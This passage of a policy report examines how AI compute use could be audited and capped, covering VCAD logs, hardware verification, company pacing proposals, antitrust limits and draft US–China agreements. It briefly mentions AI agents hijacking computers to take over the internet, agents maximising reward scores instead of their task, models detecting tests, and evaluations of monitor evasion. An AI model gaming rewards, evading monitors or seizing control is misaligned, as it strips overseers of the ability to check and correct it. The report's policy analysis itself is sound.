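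Outside estimates are too rough to replace those bills. If Anthropic's log for December 2025 had accounted for 900,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimated range for the company couldn't have ruled out another 800,000 missing from the log.

Dean and Larsen themselves don't think the basic version of VCAD is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have much more reason to get around it. They worry most about outside compute missing from the report and mislabeled capabilities work. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, as employees gradually adapt to the incentives the report creates. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure.

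How much a 6% error matters depends on the share of compute the company reports. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 66% for capabilities might really use 72%, a small difference. One that reported 20% might use 26%, nearly a third more, and one that reported 5% might use 11%, more than double. So the errors would matter most under the strictest limits. The 6% is also an estimate based on argument, not on a trial audit. In the blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail.

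A trial would need auditors with much better access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators get ongoing access similar to an employee's, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Evaluators with that access could check a report every two weeks, as long as the company couldn't remove them for finding a problem.

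### Why most plans to slow AI need such records

Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow frontier AI, except extreme ones such as switching off the chips, needs something like VCAD. A limit on research compute obviously needs it, but he thinks rules that don't mention compute do too.

Suppose a government forbids companies from using a new model for their own research until three months after its training ends. To enforce this, an inspector has to know which models are running on a company's chips, whether they are working for customers or the company's own researchers, and that the company has no other chips. A rule that every AI agent must have a monitor has the same problem, because a company could run unmonitored agents on machines the inspector doesn't know about.

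Limits on large training runs are a partial exception. Lifland allows that inspectors might be able to verify training delays without VCAD, but he thinks such delays would work badly by themselves. Researchers would continue to find better algorithms during a delay, and the company could use them all at once when training resumed. He calls this build-up a "software overhang" and notes that other countries could steal the unused improvements.

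The argument is convincing for any rule about what happens inside a company. It is weaker for a rule that only affects public releases, such as mandatory testing before a launch, because everyone can see when a company launches a model. It also doesn't show that the figures have to be public. Lifland says the verified record is the essential part, though he would like companies to publish it.

People with different views need similar records of how companies use their compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the compute that companies use for internal research. Nobody could enforce the cap without measuring that use. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they want the US government to speed up work on verification so that slowing down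 is an option.

### Checks between governments that distrust each other

An auditor in California can compare a company's log with its suppliers' bills, and a court can punish the company for lying. A Chinese inspector there couldn't rely on either, nor could an American inspector in China. Each government might also help its own companies cheat. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-related methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on compute, some of which appear below.

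| Readiness in April 2026 | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspecting data centres | Needs many people and can't be continuous |
| Usable now | Measuring a site's power use | Can't tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation |
| Usable now, if the operator cooperates | Software that recognises training jobs | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate evasion |
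| Close to ready | Locating a chip by how long its signals take | Strong protection against tampering needs more research |
| Needs years of research | Chips that count their own operations for an inspector | No working prototype |
| Needs years of research | Cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model | Not yet secure and efficient enough |
| Only an idea | Training runs that start only after several governments approve | No prototype, and no agreement on who would hold the keys |

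Most of the methods that already work suit a government regulating its own companies. The methods most needed for a treaty between rivals are generally the least developed, although inspections are an important exception. Software that identifies training jobs was 95% accurate in cooperative conditions, and even at that rate it would mislabel 50 of every 1,000 jobs.

Chips that measure their own work would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to estimates that Ansari cites. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the new chips would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. The method might be harder to impose by then, because it depends on a few chipmakers controlling the supply. Ansari estimates that this control could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

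The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about whether verification hardware that rival states could rely on can be built. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think such hardware is impossible.

One near-term method has come into use since Ansari's review, without any agreement between the United States and China. Under the American rule of November 2026, a foreign data centre that doesn't answer questions about who its customers are may be treated as a violator, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule applies once Chinese companies use more than roughly 760 H100-equivalents at a site.

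ChinaTalk's figures show how hard it is to measure another country's compute from outside. In April, it estimated that China got more than a third of its AI compute by renting chips remotely. In November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth.

### What inspectors could do without new chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, install cameras to check that they stay there, and then account for what the chips did.

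A site with 10,000 chips can run for 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those, 300,000 remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million. But ten such sites would have 3 million unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for that run if they could train one model together. Developers are getting better at training across distant sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

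*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that strict governance of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology and can reveal almost any kind of violation. These work best where employees trust that their own government won't punish them for talking to foreign inspectors, and that trust would be hard to establish in a secret national project.

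*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes equipment that governments could add to existing data centres:

1. A device on the network cable turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal what the data was.
2. Only the hashes go to the other country, and the data centre keeps the data.
3. The other country later picks some hashes at random, and the data centre has to bring the matching data into a sealed room on its own site.
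4. Computers that each side trusts, and ideally a third party's as well, run the job again and compare the result with the record.
5. A short verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The draft recommends against trying to build a processor that both would trust, because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on similar problems and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The monitoring equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

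Many parts of the system exist, but nobody seems to have built the whole thing. The computers used for checking also have to reproduce the original results exactly, but rounding can differ slightly depending on the chip, the software and how many requests were processed at once. According to the draft, recording those settings would solve this. A mismatch could still come from a software bug or an honest mistake. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, because the agreement would soon collapse if one country treated every mismatch as cheating, and cheating would be easy if it accepted every excuse.

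Cryptography could eventually replace the sealed room. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's internal numbers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it needed about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary inference. That would be far too much for every reply, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7% to the total computing, and one in 10,000 less than 1%. FlashProve can't show that a chip did nothing else that day, so it can help check the log but not find unlogged compute.

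### Trade secrets and private conversations

An auditor who can read a company's training code could also leak it, and the company's algorithms may be worth billions to a competitor. VCAD deals with this by showing the details to the auditor and publishing mostly percentages. Even the descriptions of 30 projects might reveal something about the company's plans, and Anthropic has removed much of METR's evidence from a public report for similar reasons. The risk is greater between governments because the inspectors may work for a rival's intelligence service.

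Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run code they have both approved without seeing each other's data. An inspector could use it to test a secret model and learn only the score. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protection probably wouldn't hold against every government. Companies are also developing better records for ordinary business customers. OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing, announced an open format called TRACE for hardware-backed evidence of which software ran and which rules applied to it. If cloud companies adopt it, auditors might more easily compare records from several suppliers, though the only evidence so far is a press release.

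Customers' privacy also limits what an auditor can check. A hospital or law firm may use a model on condition that the provider keeps no copy of the conversation. For these customers, the VCAD log would include the account, the model and the amount of text, but no transcript. The auditor would know how much compute the customer used but couldn't read the conversation to confirm what the compute was for. The more customers choose this privacy, the more the auditor has to rely on other evidence, such as contracts and payments, that they are real customers.

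## Can companies limit their use of compute without a treaty?

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed limits on frontier development that would be hard to enforce without something like VCAD. Any company can slow down on its own, but it may lose customers, investors and staff to rivals that keep going. Most of the proposals therefore depend on a government or on the other companies.

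### From an open letter to a White House accord

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. It had 1,224 signatures a day later, when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

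Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind signed the letter. Their reasons differed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI are worried, but it doesn't show that they would support any particular limit.

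On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing down, because he was worried about AI's growing role in AI research and about the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. But he believes an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

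Amodei wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits, and the United States to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators all the access an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, but the governments that would have to help did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

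On 29 September, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is supposed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees all three. The companies don't have to use the same auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

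None of this limits compute. A company could double its capabilities research after signing and still comply, as long as it monitored the resulting models.

The accord's terms are also weak. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government argues that a breach would be hard to prove, because the signers say they "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. That criticism is slightly too harsh, because the signers also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Still, no company faces a legal penalty for ignoring the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution"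 crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms amounted to telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

### Capping the share of compute

A company that wants to slow its capabilities research can give that research fewer chips, delay a large training run, or keep its newest model out of research for a while.

| Measure | What happens to compute | What happens to work | Example |
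|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities research | Chips move to customers and safety | Researchers run fewer experiments | A proposed 15% cap |
| Later training run | Chips intended for the run become free for a while | Existing models do the work for longer | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks |
| Waiting period for new models | Chips can stay where they are | An older model or a person does the research | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law |

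The cap has the most direct effect on compute. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with the same invented company they use to explain VCAD.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
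| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Most of the chips freed by a cap would go to customers. This makes the cap less expensive than it first appears, at least for a company like Anthropic whose customers want more compute than it can supply. The company would have more compute to sell now, though its later models would be worse.

The "before" column's figure for safety research may be fairly realistic. Anthropic calculated that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If research and development takes about 66% of the company's compute, as its spending suggests, safety gets about 4% of the total. But the 6% figure covers only one week, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety.

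Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems improve AI. A simple calculation shows why a year is plausible. Suppose a company's total compute triples every year, as OpenAI's electrical capacity did in 2024 and 2025. Cutting the share for capabilities from 66% to 15% divides the compute for capabilities by 4.4. Growth would bring it back to its level before the cap in about 16 months.

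So a fixed percentage delays progress without holding it at any particular level. To do more, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit total compute. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms and AI's own contributions to research, both of which could shorten the delay. The delay would be shorter still if only one company adopted the cap, because a rival could reach the intelligence explosion first. Dean and Larsen don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something stronger.

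In August, the AI Futures Project suggested minimum shares instead. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research. The government would measure what the models could do and adjust the percentages.

The same proposal includes a limit on risk itself, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. This would let a company choose the safest way to make progress instead of the one that uses the least compute. But 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, and assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure well.

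Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI. He prefers a law that blocks the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Under such a law, a company with good safeguards could use as much compute as it liked.

### Delaying a training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from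 theft. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

A six-week delay at one company will probably postpone the first dangerous systems by much less than six weeks, because other developers are still training their models. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). It can therefore start the delayed run in January with better methods than it had in November.

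A delayed run may not free much compute either. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at its peak. If chips achieve 40% of that in practice, about 6% of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in December 2025 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in six weeks. The next model may need much more, but Anthropic probably has more chips now too, so a delay would free most of its compute only if the new run were far larger than the earlier ones.

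Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But Anthropic could lose much of its lead by delaying, with very little effect on when somebody builds a dangerous system.

It is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. In its October share prospectus, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

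### Making new models wait

Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of about nine months.

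If a company needs 120 days to build a new model once the previous one starts helping, these are the longest delays each wait could cause.

| Wait | Time per model | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | – |
| 14 days | 134 days | 12% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 75% |
| 270 days | 390 days | 225% |

The real delays would be shorter than 14 or 90 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. They would lose very little time if that model were almost as good as the new one, and nearly the whole wait if the new one were much better. So a waiting period slows research most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when Amodei is most worried about AI research getting out of control.

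A waiting period gives a company time to test a new model before that model can influence its successor, but it doesn't return the work to people. Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August. An older Claude could continue to do so during the wait.

A law would have to define when the wait begins. If it begins when training ends, a company could use an unfinished version of the model for research before then. The law would also have to specify who decides whether a project is about safety or capabilities, the same problem that makes VCAD difficult. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say whether anyone checks Anthropic's compliance with its own 14-day wait.

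### OpenAI's limit on prediction

OpenAI proposes to limit the model instead of the compute. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that companies agree on a level of perplexity and not go past it until they have better ways to monitor AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This logarithm would be 0.92 for a model that always gave the right token a 40% chance, and 0.69 if the chance were 50%.

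OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The company expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

That may not be far away. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

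Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

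Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its own figures. His main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Later reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. OpenAI's older models show the problem clearly. The capability score in this table is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and the figures come from IT之家.

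| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

A perplexity limit could therefore move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without reducing the total for capabilities research. Kaplan thinks this might make models less safe, because an agent trained on badly designed rewards may learn to maximize its score instead of doing the intended task. Anthropic's larger pretrained models also do slightly better on its automated tests for misalignment, though this may be partly because they are better at detecting tests.

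Companies could also cheat by making a model worse at prediction without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but would be terrible at predicting words containing it. If one token in 1,000 had a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of e^−100, its score would get worse by 0.1. A model at 0.76 would then score 0.86, which is further from the limit than GPT-5-era progress would suggest, but it would be just as dangerous. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be useful as one of several measures.

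Pachocki admits most of these weaknesses, including that companies use different test data. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, such as benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside audits and a waiting period before internal use. Companies would find this combination harder to game, but it would also be harder to turn into a single limit they could all agree on.

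The two companies also disagree about who should be in charge. OpenAI would rely on standards that developers share, while Amodei wants a law and a regulator, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI hasn't said who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the monitoring milestone is undefined.

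### Why an agreement between companies might be illegal

If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a contract to use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research, they might be breaking the Sherman Act. This is the main US antitrust law, and it prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

According to Holland & Knight, if a court saw the contract as a plain agreement to produce less, it would be automatically illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. If the limit was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Companies would therefore face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each chose its own training schedule.

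Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to cap compute. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. AI companies could reply that a compute cap is different because it gives customers more service now, even if they have to wait longer for better models. But they could make that argument only if the court was willing to weigh the cap's benefits against its harms.

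A company that slows down alone doesn't have this problem, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. Anthropic's training delay and its 14-day wait are examples, but the limits that would do most to slow the whole industry would require rivals to agree.

The government could help, but it would have to act formally. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies said that officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. So Trump's signature on the White House accord probably wouldn't protect a compute cap that the six companies negotiated at one of their regular meetings.

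The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to companies that do research together. Holland & Knight considers it only partial protection for pacing, and its purpose is to encourage joint research rather than agreements to do less research. Congress could create a new exemption for specific safety agreements. It could also set the limit itself, so each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

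Unlike an exemption, a legal limit would also bind a company that didn't want to join. But Congress could pass an exemption without first deciding what the right limit was. Either would need careful drafting, because companies that meet to discuss their research budgets could easily start discussing prices.

### Would the limits favour the largest companies?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulations that suit it. Tech Trenches makes the accusation more specific, arguing that Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion by selling shares, can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait much more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up.

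Percentage caps have a similar effect. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, a 15% cap would leave OpenAI about 261,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research and SpaceXAI about 92,000. A new developer might have no customers to use the other 85% of its chips. A regulator could exempt companies below a certain size, but then it would have to decide when a challenger was large enough to be dangerous.

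The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is a typical case of companies writing their own rules, according to UA.News's Chinese article. He argues that companies usually do this slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. He may be right about the debate, but some of the lobbying was private. In October, the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then said it would revise that part, and Amodei's November essay supports letting states go further than a federal law in most areas.

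Pacing may also benefit the leading companies financially. Each new model costs more than the last, so investors might welcome a slower race, as the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti has argued. That gives the companies a reason to keep their promises, but it also makes their motives easier to question. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and his company sells the chips that a faster race requires.

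### Would rivals follow?

Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies often become more interested in the practice. OpenAI admitted evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which fits this account. But letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up most of a company's research compute. In Gan's model, a single careful lab achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would.

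OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were being equally careful. The pause lasted a few weeks, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether its Astra model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, so one reckless company could lower the standard for others.

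A US law would solve this problem among American developers, but not between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer algorithms to steal. That is probably true to some extent, but it would be less true of a Chinese developer that relied mainly on its own research. The American lead would shrink if Chinese companies slowed less than American ones.

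It is also uncertain whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, identifies three assumptions behind the employees' letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that the ability to slow down is a good response. If each assumption independently had a 70% chance of being true, there would be about a 34% chance that all three were. Slower progress could also delay new medicines and other benefits. Fist and Khan think good preparation might make the risks manageable even if AI advances faster than it does today.

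They want the government to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The AI Futures Project agrees that preparation would make pacing cheaper and more effective, but believes the government could already order companies to slow down with very little preparation. Waiting for better evidence avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but leaves less time to make a limit work if AI research is accelerating as quickly as METR's results suggest.

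## What would an international agreement on dividing compute contain?

An American law could hold every US developer to the same limit, but binding Chinese developers would require an agreement with China. No government appears to be negotiating one that covers compute. Researchers have drafted several, which differ on whether the world should build more chips, who should have them and what should happen to a country that cheats.

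*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest agreement, a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let many companies continue, but slowly and in public, so that nobody builds superintelligence before 2040. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) announced the plan in July as a recommendation, not a prediction.

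Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would sell advanced chips only to countries that accept international inspections. The Oxford memo by Abecassis and colleagues asks middle-sized economies to build frontier models together. (Adrien Abecassis worked on the memo, and David Abecassis on the MIRI agreement.)

| Design | Who gets compute | For which uses | Who decides | Response to cheating |
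|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Owners who keep their chips in monitored sites | Running existing models, and small training runs | A US–China council, which could add members | Sanctions, then other ways to disrupt the project |
| Plan A | Companies in many countries, in data centres that rivals can audit | Anything governments haven't agreed to ban | Governments, by bargaining | Each side can destroy the other's data centres |
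| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Countries that meet the agency's standards | Large training runs after a risk assessment, smaller ones freely | National regulators, following shared standards | No more advanced chips |
| Middle-power programme | Members, who pool their machines | Building frontier models for the members | The members together | There is no limit to break, but a member could stop paying |

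### A ban on large training runs

The MIRI agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

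Governments would track down existing chips and move them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of its peak speed, it could reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but would take five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. So a small group could break the lower limit without anyone noticing, but would need many hidden clusters to break the upper one quickly.

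The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would make sure that approved training runs used only known methods, because a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

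This part of the plan would work less well now, because Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research and interviewing the staff wouldn't reliably reveal what the model had been working on. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that a halt has to begin before AI can do much of AI development. Otherwise, governments would have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring than their agreement includes.

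The plan would also have the United States give up its technological lead, and the proposal acknowledges that neither government is ready to sign. It suggests starting with smaller steps, such as measures to build trust and make AI development more transparent. Its main argument is that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, far more than any government would tolerate from a nuclear plant. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that a five-year pause would remove most of it, has much less reason to accept decades of restrictions.

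### More chips, in public view

In AI Futures Project's scenario *Plan A*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, says the project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips.

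Companies would still compete, but they would have to publish their AI research. A company that must publish a better algorithm can't use it to get far ahead, so it has less reason to hurry. Immediate publication was also one of the few remedies that worked in Gan's model of racing labs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that data centres that train AI would also report basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, to a public database.

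Plan A would considerably change each country's share of compute, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson.

| | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

Total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Even with a smaller share, the United States would have thousands of times more compute in 2040 than in 2030. That might make the deal easier for the US government to accept, although a government that cares mainly about staying ahead of China would probably pay more attention to each country's share.

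### Who would settle a disagreement?

In the scenario, the United States and China disagree over what companies may do with their compute. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. The method could be extremely valuable, but a model that keeps learning might develop dangerous abilities after passing its safety tests. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies in the United States.

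A critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no other procedure. The plan explains in detail how the two governments could watch and destroy each other's compute, but it says hardly anything about how they would decide which uses to allow. The critique points out that countries usually sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by force. For example, the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to produce different results than a pure contest of power would.

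One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that publishing research and giving each side power over the other's compute would be a big improvement, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. The critic answered that this vagueness would make governments less likely to sign. A Chinese leader, the critic said, would be trading an uncertain danger from AI for the definite danger that an American president could cripple China's economy, perhaps over an unrelated dispute.

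The critic is right that seeing how a rival uses its chips doesn't settle how it should use them. An agreement would need to name a decision-maker and also set a default for when its members disagree. The MIRI agreement has a council, but if its only members are the United States and China, they can still disagree. If companies may use a new method only when both governments approve, the Chinese company then has to wait, whereas if they may use it until both governments object, the company can go ahead. The MIRI agreement bans large training runs by default. Plan A could add a default for new methods without designing a whole international institution, though the two countries would probably argue about which one to choose.

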